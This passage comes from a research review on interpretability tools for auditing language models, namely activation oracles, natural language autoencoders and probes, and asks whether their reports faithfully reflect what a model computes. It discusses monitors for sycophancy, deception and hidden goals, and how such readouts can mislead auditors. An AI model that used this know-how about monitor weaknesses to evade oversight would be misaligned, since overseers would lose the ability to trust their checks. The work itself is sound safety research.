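An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The oracle reached 0.60 with activations from the whole reply, and 0.55 when it had to predict from the tokens just before the answer whether the target would say A or B. A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high. The comparison therefore does not establish how much information about sycophancy the oracle could have found in the activations. The test also had only ten cases of each kind, which gives the AUC of 0.60 a standard error of roughly 0.13, so the oracle could be no better than chance or moderately good.

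The result was plainer in the arithmetic test, where the oracle had to predict the target's answer to a problem before the target had written any of it. The oracle gave the same few numbers every time, including "10" and "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. The target may not have worked out the answer by that point, but that wouldn't justify the oracle's confident predictions.

A third test kept the words the same and varied what the target had read before them. Some puzzles were complete and others lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers chose neutral phrases that appeared in the target's reasoning about both kinds, such as "That means we only need to", and gave the oracle the activations from those phrases alone. The oracle classified both members of the pair the same way in 53 of 54 pairs, and it never identified the missing fact.

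The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack. But when the researchers edited an earlier step so that the model backtracked for a different reason, the oracles' correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the activations. The researchers describe these results as "a meaningful negative update" on the released oracles, but think the problems can be fixed.

### Conclusions that the target never drew

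A verbalizer can mislead an auditor without recovering the whole text. One or two clues may be enough for it to infer an answer itself, as in the barmbrack example. Accuracy tests can't distinguish that inference from one the target made, because both are equally correct. Comparing the verbalizer with random guessing doesn't help either, since a verbalizer that reasons well from real clues will easily beat guessing. Of Li and colleagues' experiments, the one whose target lacked the relevant facts isolates this problem best, because the activations held at most the person's name and the verbalizer supplied the rest of any correct answer.

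The study of the Qwen3 oracles includes a more realistic case, in which Chinese language models have learned about politically censored events but often give false accounts of them or refuse to discuss them. An oracle for such a model can reveal this information without reading it from the activations, because the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the same model and learned about the same events. On some topics, the oracle revealed censored information more readily when the researchers gave it no activations, perhaps because the oracle training had weakened its tendency to refuse.

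The wording of a question can also supply content for the verbalizer's answer. In the coin example, Li and colleagues added a wrong answer to the question. The trained verbalizer corrected a tentative suggestion of the forint to the New Zealand dollar, but when the wording was that the currency "must be" the shekel, it answered that it was "indeed the Shekel".

Li and colleagues found that an unrelated model made a much worse verbalizer, which makes the problem of shared knowledge harder to avoid. When they trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it scored 0.20 or less on all six fact tasks, while a Llama verbalizer scored between 0.41 and 0.84. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes the general pattern to architecture rather than to special insight models have into themselves, because a model already works in its own representational space, whereas a different model has to learn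 a translation. Whatever the cause, the gap gives researchers a practical reason to build verbalizers from the target model, and such verbalizers share the target's assumptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* concedes this about its own NLA and doesn't separate what the NLA reads from the activations from what it already assumes.

Auditors will find the error hard to notice when the verbalizer is a copy of the target, because the two models share assumptions. The copy will tend to produce the same conclusions that the target would produce if prompted, so its report will resemble the target's own output. The report may even be a fair prediction of what the target would output later, but the target may not have computed those conclusions yet.

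### A benchmark built against text inversion

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) accept much of this criticism in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, and try to build better oracles and a fairer test. They argue that an oracle learns to guess plausible answers to the *LatentQA* questions, because the questions ask about details of a complicated prompt that often can't be retrieved from the activations.

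Their replacement starts from the target's own written reasoning. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, cuts a piece of reasoning in two and writes a question about the second half. It is told to choose a question that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half, but that might plausibly be answered from the activations. The oracle sees only those activations. This makes text inversion less useful, but how much less depends on how well Claude chooses the questions.

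Their benchmark, AObench, has eleven parts. One, much like the swimming-pool test, checks whether the oracle's answers differ when it receives activations from identical words in different contexts. In others, it must predict which answer the target would give if someone interrupted its reasoning, name a missing piece of information, or detect sycophancy. Further parts penalize vague answers and invented details.

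On a scale adjusted so that guessing scores zero, an oracle trained by Karvonen and colleagues' recipe scored 0.244. Replacing the *LatentQA* questions raised this to 0.310. The full recipe, which also trains on the target's own writing, reads five neighbouring layers and inserts the activations more strongly, reached 0.435. The researchers call the gains in capability "marginal" and put more weight on the oracle being less vague and easier to use. Oracles they trained on narrow tasks could match linear probes but never clearly beat them. This is a modest result for such an expressive model, but it is slightly reassuring about where the answers come from, because a linear probe has no knowledge of the world and can't reason from recovered text.

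Bauer and colleagues also dispute the earlier result on sycophancy. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which lowers accuracy to chance even if the oracle gives "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic cases. On their version of the task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. This is a good reason to distrust accuracy, but it doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the earlier study's 0.60 was already an AUC. Differences between the models and datasets, or the small number of cases, could account for the rest.

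Their better argument is that an oracle that fails with very few activations may not have received the relevant ones. On a task of explaining why an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is about to backtrack, Karvonen and colleagues' original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With 50, it did better than a text-only model that had read the full context.

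### What a text-only baseline leaves open

Li and colleagues' first experiment shows that the answers verbalizers gave were also available from the input text. It doesn't show that verbalizers ignore activations, because the trained verbalizer received only the question and the activations, and it could hardly have answered 64% of the questions from the question alone. But a benchmark of this kind can't distinguish a verbalizer that reconstructs the text from one that reads an answer the target model has already computed.

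There is also something odd about the baseline. An activation $h$ depends only on the input text $x$ and the target's weights $\theta$:

$$h = f_\theta(x)$$

A text-only baseline built from the same model has both $x$ and $\theta$. As it reads the text, it computes much the same activations and may use them to answer. The baseline should therefore score as well as the verbalizer even if the verbalizer reads the target's conclusions perfectly, as long as the baseline reaches the same conclusions and can put them into words.

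Bauer and colleagues make this point about their own baseline, a copy of the target model trained like an oracle but given text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle in an early run, but they are too unsure of the result to present it as strong evidence. They write that if the result held on every task, oracles would have no advantage as monitors. Oracles would still be useful for checking whether a particular activation contains some piece of information, or for auditing a model other than the one they were copied from. Auditors investigating a suspected hidden goal are often in this last situation, because the model they are auditing has had training that the verbalizer has not.

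The inverter results give some support to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' reply that a single activation leaves less room for inference than a whole transcript. A BLEU score of 13 is far below 95, and an NLA has only one activation. However, a rough reconstruction was still enough to answer almost half of the questions about currencies. The inverters' mistakes also resemble those of NLAs, which may get a historical dynasty right but name the wrong king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also describe some of the content in their own evaluations, such as a user's gender or occupation, as "inferrable from context", so a text-only model could presumably infer it too.

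Karvonen and colleagues answered Li and colleagues more directly, by rerunning PersonaQA with their own oracles. They used shuffled attributes so that stereotypes about names could not help. Their oracles reached 14% on open models, which is hard to explain by text inversion or by the oracles' own knowledge. This result contradicts the strong claim that verbalizers report only what they already know, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that an auditor can't assume a given answer came from the target.

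### Changing the target and keeping the text

The most basic control is to run the verbalizer without activations, or with activations from an unrelated text. If it still gives the same answer, the answer came from its own weights or from the question. The study of the Qwen3 oracles recommends this as a standard check, together with tasks that text inversion can't solve. Neither check takes much effort, and the first would have immediately revealed the problem with the censored topics.

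In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), the verbalizer turns an activation into text without seeing any question, and a second model then answers from that text alone. The wording of a question therefore can't influence the verbalizer's text, and an auditor can check whether that text supports the answer. The verbalizer can still add details of its own when it writes the text.

To rule out text inversion, researchers can keep the visible words the same and vary the earlier context, as in the swimming-pool test. Li and colleagues propose a stronger test that uses inputs on which the target and the verbalizer would give different answers. If the activations move the verbalizer towards the target's answer, it is probably using information from the target. Facts from after the verbalizer's training cut-off would serve the same purpose.

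Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, varied the target's weights instead. They gave the same prompts to fine-tuned copies of one model, each hiding a different secret word, and used an NLA verbalizer trained only on the original model to explain the copies' activations. At the positions where the text was identical, the explanations included the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. The text, the verbalizer and its prompt were the same for every copy, so the difference must have come from the activations.

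Counting the wrong words is essential to this design. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar count and finds that the verbalizer rarely names a word belonging to another model, except for generic words such as "book" and "song". For one Qwen model, "book" appeared in 40% of the explanations for copies that were hiding something else, so a high success rate at detecting "book" would not by itself show that the verbalizer reads activations well.

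This control rules out text inversion and guesses from the verbalizer's general knowledge, but not inference from clues. A model that hints at the word "moon" without saying it may represent only night, tides and orbits, and the verbalizer may infer "moon" from them. To rule that out, a researcher would need to show that the activation encodes the word separately from its associations, for example with a probe too simple to make the inference.

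## The case that decodable information may go unused

Even if a verbalizer passes all of these controls and its report does come from the activation, the target model may not use the content that the report describes. Researchers who study probes encountered this problem before verbalizers existed. Between 2019 and 2021 they worked out why a probe's accuracy is weak evidence about a model's behaviour, and most of their argument also applies to verbalizers.

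### Accurate probes and random labels

Probes had become popular because they could read grammatical properties, such as part of speech, from a language model's activations with very high accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether this accuracy shows that the activations encode grammar or only that the probe itself has learned grammar. They noted that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input.

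Their test is called a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 tags that the real task uses, so that "dog" might count as tag 12 wherever it appears. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising the word and memorising its label. The probe's *selectivity* is the gap between its two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}$$

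On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. We can learn little from the network's high score on the real tags, because it did almost as well on the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

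Researchers still use controls of this kind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning help a model when patched into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the study also trains probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 of the original probes outperform those trained on shuffled labels.

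Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to handicapping the probe. If the aim is to measure how much information an activation $R$ holds about a property $T$, they argued, the right quantity is the mutual information

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property at the start and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe $q$ gives an estimate of the second term, $H_q(T \mid R)$, which on average is never too low. So

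$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

and the better the probe predicts, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true value. On this view researchers should always use the strongest probe they can train, and it makes no difference whether the probe "learned the task" or the activation "encodes" it.

If no two sentences produce the same activations, one can in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations hold exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore teach researchers about language but nothing about the model. Li and colleagues' inverter rebuilt short passages almost word for word from their activations, which suggests that in practice the activations at every token together preserve nearly all the information in the text.

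Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how *easy* a property is to extract, but they did not propose a way to measure this. Ease matters because the model's later layers can use only what they can extract. However, neither side of this debate had yet tested whether a model uses a property that a probe can read.

### Properties that the task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They built training sets in which a chosen property could not help with this task. One set contained only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so a model gained nothing by representing tense. For comparison, they trained other models on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

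A probe for tense worked about equally well whether the training used past-tense pairs or ordinary pairs. On one type of model, it scored 82.8% and 82.9% respectively, where guessing would score 50%. Results were similar for probes of whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the models' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors, probe accuracy for tense fell to a little over 60%, but it was still above chance and about the same whether or not tense could help with the task. They also trained models to judge whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* begin with the same letter, and inserted a *c* into half of the strings at random. A probe could tell well above chance whether a string contained the *c*, even though it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller models retained less of this information,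 so models may keep information they have no use for partly because they have spare capacity.

These were small networks trained for a single task. A modern language model learns to predict all kinds of text, so most properties are relevant to something it does. But an auditor asks about one behaviour at a time, and a model that routinely represents a user's nationality will do so even when its reply doesn't depend on nationality.

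### Removing a property

In 2020 another group turned the question into an experiment. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, reasoned that if a model uses a property, deleting that property from its activations should make its output worse. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and proceeded roughly as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property from the activations.
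2. Project the activations so that the directions this probe relied on are gone.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Pass the cleaned activations on to the layer that predicts words, and measure how often it still gets the word right.

Deleting directions does some damage, whatever they encode, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, the model's word predictions were about 94% accurate. The table gives percentages for all six properties.

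| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (fine categories) | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (coarse categories) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

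The probe could read where phrases start and end about as well as it could read some of the other properties, yet deleting this information did no harm. The hardest property to read, a word's grammatical relation to other words, was among the most damaging to delete. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties. Six properties are too few to reveal a weak correlation, but the phrase boundaries clearly show that a probe can read information the model does not use.

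The phrase-boundary results are a counterexample only for this layer and this output, however. The researchers deleted the information at the end of the network, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have finished using phrase boundaries. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than deleting random directions did. The method also leaves in place whatever a linear probe can't find, and it removes anything that happens to correlate with what the probe does find.

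### One hundred messages

A small invented case shows how a reader can be accurate about a model and still miss what drives it. Say an activation holds two values. The value $u$ is 1 if the user's message mentions a deadline, and $v$ is 1 if the user sounds anxious. The model gives a short reply whenever $u = 1$ and a long one whenever $u = 0$, and it ignores $v$. People with deadlines tend to be anxious, so the two values agree in 90 of 100 messages:

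| | Anxious ($v=1$) | Calm ($v=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline ($u=1$) | 45 | 5 |
| No deadline ($u=0$) | 5 | 45 |

A reader that has access only to $v$ and reports its value as $u$ is right $45 + 45 = 90$ times out of 100. It also predicts the length of the reply correctly 90 times, compared with 50 for guessing. But if a researcher flips $v$ in every activation and leaves $u$ alone, none of the 100 replies changes, whereas flipping $u$ instead changes all of them.

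A control task would not reveal the problem here, because a reader that copies a single number is too simple to memorise anything. Checking the report against the facts would not reveal it either, because the report "the user is anxious" is correct. The report also comes from the activation and accompanies 45 of the 50 short replies, so a developer who wanted longer replies might train the model to give less weight to anxiety. The replies would stay just as short.

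The reader's accuracy also depends on who writes the messages. If the next 100 messages come from people who are anxious for other reasons, and $v$ agrees with $u$ in only 60 of them, the reader's score drops to 60 even though nothing inside the model has changed.

### More expressive readers, and properties nobody chose

Hewitt and Liang worried about probes with a thousand hidden units, and a verbalizer has billions of parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a language model as a probe and gave it a control task with random part-of-speech labels. The model scored 74.5% on this task, less than 20 points below its score on the real labels, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure. *Probing via Prompting* attributes this result to the measure, because its other experiments had pointed to the opposite conclusion, and questions whether random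 labels guarantee that only the probe can be responsible for the score. Whether or not the measure is at fault, the standard check on a probe becomes hard to interpret when the probe is a language model.

When a linear probe can read a property from an activation, that suggests the target model can too, because later layers begin by multiplying the activation by a matrix of weights and so can probably compute the same weighted sum. If extracting the property takes a decoder as expressive as a complete language model, there is less reason to expect that the rest of the target model extracts it.

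With a verbalizer, unlike a probe, nobody also chooses in advance which properties to look for. A researcher who trains a probe for tense has labelled examples, can construct a control task, and ends up with a direction to delete. A verbalizer supplies only a sentence, with no labels and no direction. One substitute for deleting a direction is to edit an NLA's explanation and reconstruct the activation from the edited text, but this has its own problems.

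The freedom to mention anything also produces coincidences. Suppose an auditor compares five transcripts, some of which contain misbehaviour, and looks for content that appears in the explanations for exactly those transcripts. An unused property that is present or absent at random, like a coin toss, matches the pattern with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32}$$

Among 320 such properties, about ten will match perfectly. An auditor who reads hundreds of explanations is therefore much more likely to find a coincidental match than a probe researcher who tests one property chosen beforehand, and the auditor will naturally remember the matches that sound like motives.

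### Readable content that failed to control behaviour

Several 2026 studies repeated the comparison between reading and control on newer models. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, 50 questions about invented things, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds perfectly (AUC 1.000). Yet the model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

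The researchers then took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of question and added it to the model's activations as it replied. The model refused less often, whereas it should have refused more often if it used this direction to decide when to refuse. A second direction, derived from the output weights for cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately", also separated the two kinds of question, and this one did reduce made-up answers to about 40%. It was nearly perpendicular (about 83°) to the direction the researchers associated with refusing.

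For a different behaviour, the same direction worked for both detection and control. Gemma normally wraps JSON data in unwanted formatting marks. A single direction separated wrapped from clean output, and adding it removed the marks every time. An auditor cannot tell from a high detection score alone whether the direction that detects a behaviour also controls it.

Gemma could still be using information about whether a place is invented, because many different directions separate the two kinds of question and the researchers did not test them all. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the general point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". In Galeone and colleagues' own results, Llama 3.2-1B refused every question about an invented thing, even though its cautious-words direction was also nearly perpendicular to its refusal direction. Some information about what was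 real must therefore have reached its replies by another route.

People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a share that has fallen in price, than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They used 756 pairs of prompts to build a direction for "settled" in the model's activations, and the direction also separated open from settled outcomes in prompts not used to build it. The model then had to choose a stake between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

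Like $v$ in the invented case, the "settled" direction predicted the output only because it varied along with other things. Stakes were 84 francs higher for prompts whose activations were one standard deviation further along the direction. But once the researchers controlled for features of the prompts such as the topic and the amount of money, the difference shrank to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the correlation between the change in the activation and the change in the stake was 0.07.

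Steering confirmed that the link was weak. Pushing the activations towards "settled" raised the average stake by 7 to 15 francs, depending on steering strength, and pushing them the other way also raised it, by 12 francs. The median change was zero at every strength. This null result would be more convincing if the same steering had clearly changed the model's judgments about whether an outcome was settled. In a side experiment, steering with a similar direction raised the share of scenarios that the model labelled "realized" only from 14% to 20%. The model may not use this content when it sets a stake, or the steering may have barely altered the content.

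In the third study, *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that tells true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They broke the activations down into sparse autoencoder features and ranked the features twice, once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common.

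Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting 16 features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and deleting 16 random features flipped 1%. Deleting the whole probe direction flipped 18%, so this probe had found something that the model uses, but the probe's weights did not show which parts of it mattered. The deletions also did not make the model honest. In one test, nearly all of the flips went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

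### What a probe estimates

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in their position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe what these experiments have in common. They ask researchers to state an *estimand*, which is the quantity that would answer their question if they could compute it exactly. A probe's estimand is decodability. For an output $y$, such as a refusal, and an internal representation $h$, it concerns whether

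$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

That is, whether knowing $h$ helps to predict $y$. A claim about use has a different estimand,

$$p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$$

where $do$ means that a researcher has set the representation to $\tilde h$ and let the rest of the run continue. No amount of data about the first quantity settles the second. If a layer predicts refusals very well, the layer may be producing them, or an earlier layer may encode something else that influences both this layer and the refusal.

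These are the first two rungs of a ladder that Joshi and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The third rung concerns single cases, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that it gave a harmful answer to. Answering such a question requires further assumptions about what else stays fixed. Whether a model gave a particular reply because it suspected it was being tested, which an auditor might ask, is also a third-rung question.

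The wording of research papers tends to blur these differences. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They call these gaps potential because a verb such as "encodes" sounds causal to some readers and not to others. Verbalizers are likely to add to the confusion because they choose the verbs themselves, whereas a probe outputs only a label or a score, which a researcher then describes. A verbalizer might write "the model is trying to please the user", which is a causal claim, even if no one has tested it by intervening on the model.

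### Identifying a state without saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld imagine an NLA explanation containing two claims. The first is that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second is that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first claim *identifies* the state by giving enough detail to distinguish it from others, while the second *characterises* it by describing what it does. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the activation from the first claim alone. If so, an auditor could delete the second claim, or replace it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, and the score would be about the same.

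In their other example, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When Anthropic researchers replaced the model's internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The model's internal state for Texas could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both phrases refer to Texas, but only the first hints at how the model got from the question to the answer. If a reconstructor recovered nothing but Texas from either phrase, it would score them equally. Šekrst and Geld compare such a description to a witness's account that lets the police pick a suspect out of a lineup but leaves open what the suspect did.

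The probing studies had shown that a model can contain information without using it. The paper adds that one fluent sentence can both identify information in an activation and characterise how the model uses it, with evidence only for the identification. In the case of the anxious users, "the user sounds anxious" identifies something the activation contains, but "so the model is keeping its reply short" is a false account of how the model uses it. The paper proposes that NLA reports print the two kinds of claim in separate fields and mark every untested characterisation as a hypothesis.

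The division is less clean than the example about bad news suggests, which Šekrst and Geld present as a limiting case. They accept that characterising words can shift the reconstruction too. Some content is also about what the model will do. If an activation encodes a plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit", a correct description of that content comes close to describing its role, although the model could still end the line differently. Hidden goals may be similar, so the gap between content and role might be smaller for them than for phrase boundaries or anxious users, but it would still take an intervention to find out.

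### What a located state is good for

A defender of verbalizers can accept all of this and reply that verbalizers still greatly narrow the search. Without one, an auditor who wants to explain a model's short replies has to choose among thousands of possible concepts, dozens of layers and every token position. If a verbalizer lists ten candidates that include both the deadline and the anxiety, the auditor can flip each of them in turn. Ten experiments will show that the deadline affects reply length and the anxiety does not, and only one of the ten is needed to rule out the anxiety.

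Elazar and colleagues treat probing as a first step, because a model cannot use a property that its activations do not contain. A probe that fails to find the property can therefore save a researcher the trouble of an intervention. Ravichander and colleagues likewise think that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. A negative result from a verbalizer is less reliable, since the verbalizer may leave out content that it could have reported.

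Tiwari and colleagues give a more direct example of a readout that helped to find a cause. They chose 16 features by combining the probe's weights with how strongly each feature fires. Deleting those features flipped 17.6% of answers, nearly as many as deleting the entire probe direction. Deleting the 16 features that aligned best with the probe, regardless of how strongly they fired, flipped only 6.1%. The probe was a good guide to causes only when the researchers combined it with firing strength and tested the result.

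Šekrst and Geld largely agree with the reply. Tracing a model's computation by hand takes a lot of work for every prompt, and they accept that NLAs can do the laborious part, which is locating the state. They object to auditors who stop there. They also doubt that the advice to treat explanations as hypotheses helps where it matters most, in production models. If an NLA reports a hidden goal in such a model, auditors have no planted goal to check the report against.

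That doubt seems partly right. An auditor can test whether a state affects behaviour by intervening on the production model itself, without needing a planted goal. But even if changing it stops the misbehaviour, that doesn't settle whether to call the state a goal, a memory of an instruction, or a tendency towards certain outputs, because all three could respond to the edit in the same way.

The role of a state may not matter for some purposes. A monitor that flags conversations for human review only has to predict misbehaviour, and a reader of $v$ that is right 90 times out of 100 could be worth running. A pragmatic school of interpretability research similarly argues that methods should be judged by their performance on useful tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test set carries over to new situations only if the method has picked up something that stays relevant there,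 and they cite probes that failed when the data changed. A monitor that reads anxiety works only while the anxious users are also the users with deadlines, and its past accuracy can't be used to predict when that will change.

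## Does accurate reconstruction show that an explanation is true?

An accurate reconstruction may not show that a state contains what an NLA's explanation claims. Each explanation comes with a reconstruction score, which seems to offer a check that activation oracles lack, because a false description should lead to the wrong activation and score badly. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, notes that people mainly judge NLAs by this score. Šekrst and Geld objected that a good reconstruction doesn't show what a state does.

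### How a false claim can earn a high score

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the message about Lisbon and the barmbrack, the target model represented the fruit loaf but never inferred a nationality. The verbalizer writes, "The user is Irish and plays the fiddle." In training, it usually wrote "Irish" when an activation encoded barmbrack, so the reconstructor learned to reconstruct barmbrack from the word "Irish". The nationality claim therefore raises the score, even though it is false as a description of the activation. The fiddle claim is also false, but mentions of fiddles never correlated with anything in the activations, so the reconstructor ignores it and it only takes up a few words.

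*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* contains a short proof that no reconstruction score can rule out errors like "Irish". Let $\sigma$ be any rule that swaps texts one for one, such as exchanging "Irish" and "Canadian" wherever they occur. Now build a second NLA whose verbalizer applies $\sigma$ to everything it writes, and whose reconstructor undoes the swap before reading. For any explanation $z$ from the original verbalizer, the new reconstruction is

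$$AR\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(z))\big) = AR(z)$$

The second NLA rebuilds every activation exactly as well as the original, but anyone who reads its explanations will take Irish users for Canadians.

The proof shows that these two NLAs get the same score, but not that training would ever produce the second one. The warm start initially gives an NLA's words their usual meanings. Experiments are needed to determine how well the words keep those meanings.

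### Anthropic's own checks

The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a code that people can't read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw explanations turn into garbled text while FVE went up in some early runs without the warm start. To look for subtler codes in their finished NLAs, they tried shuffling the explanations' bullet points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French. Each change caused only a small drop in FVE, and the drop did not grow over training.

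This is good evidence against a code that relies on word order or odd phrasing. It is weaker evidence against false claims with a plain meaning, because a French translation of "the user is Irish" would be just as false and just as useful to the reconstructor.

Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One compressed the explanation to two or three sentences, and the other removed claims that contradicted each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count these drops as signs of a code, because both rewrites discard information and were expected to lower FVE. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so the drop after removing them suggests that some false claims help the reconstructor.

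They also studied confabulation, meaning confident statements that the activation does not support. Since nobody has a list of what an activation contains, they checked claims about the input text instead. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and compare them with the document. The documents supported claims about themes more often than claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a chronicle, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the document's subject.

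Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from explanations one at a time and found that, on average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false but related claim also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one, presumably because a false claim can still convey the topic. For example, an explanation that names the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history. Both differences were noisy within individual texts, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

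Further training greatly improved reconstruction but did not make the explanations more accurate. FVE typically rose from 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to 0.6–0.8 by the end of training, while the share of false claims stayed roughly flat, even though the deletion result gives a reason to expect it to fall. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning does not directly encourage confabulation.

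None of these checks covers claims about the model's thinking, such as "the model suspects a test". *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* discusses WorkspaceBench, a 2026 benchmark whose creators found that nearly every NLA explanation contained at least one claim that the surrounding text contradicted. They argue that if a tool's checkable claims are largely false, its uncheckable ones deserve little confidence. A defender of NLAs could answer that they are better at themes than at details such as the name of a chronicle, and that a suspicion of being tested is more like a theme. That may be right, but the only evidence for it comes from claims about texts rather than about the model's thinking.

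### An NLA that learned from false descriptions

If the score favoured true explanations, training should be able to repair an NLA that starts out with false ones. Two researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's released code. For the warm start, they had Claude identify the features it would normally describe, then write related but entirely false statements. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. This NLA and one with the normal warm start then went through the same reinforcement learning, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in both NLAs' explanations of 1,000 new texts.

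| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start ended up with nearly as good a reconstruction score as the NLA with the normal start, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, meaning that they did not fit the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites this as a real case where the reconstruction score is high but a reader can't trust the explanations. The NLA with the normal start is also worrying, because its claims became less plausible as its reconstruction improved.

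The experimenters suggest two possible reasons. The first is that a few true fragments may be enough for reconstruction. Even when Claude had to write falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last paragraph of an explanation, which describes that word, matters far more to reconstruction than the others. An NLA they trained on last paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67, which directly supports this reason. The second, which could also be true, is that the falsehoods vary with the text in a regular way. If Claude tends to write one kind of falsehood about crafts and another about sport, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the falsehood.

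In a variation on the experiment, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start. Reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 of about 780 steps. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it gave the reconstructor no information and took up part of the 150-token limit. Training therefore removes text that doesn't vary with the activation, but the same reason for removal doesn't apply to a false claim that does vary.

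The target model was small and somewhat old, and the researchers used a fifth of the documents that Anthropic had used. Better NLAs confabulate less. The same researchers report that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details fit the text. But its FVE was only 0.61, so it reconstructed activations less accurately than the smaller model's NLA, even though its claims were more often true.

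### Changing one claim at a time

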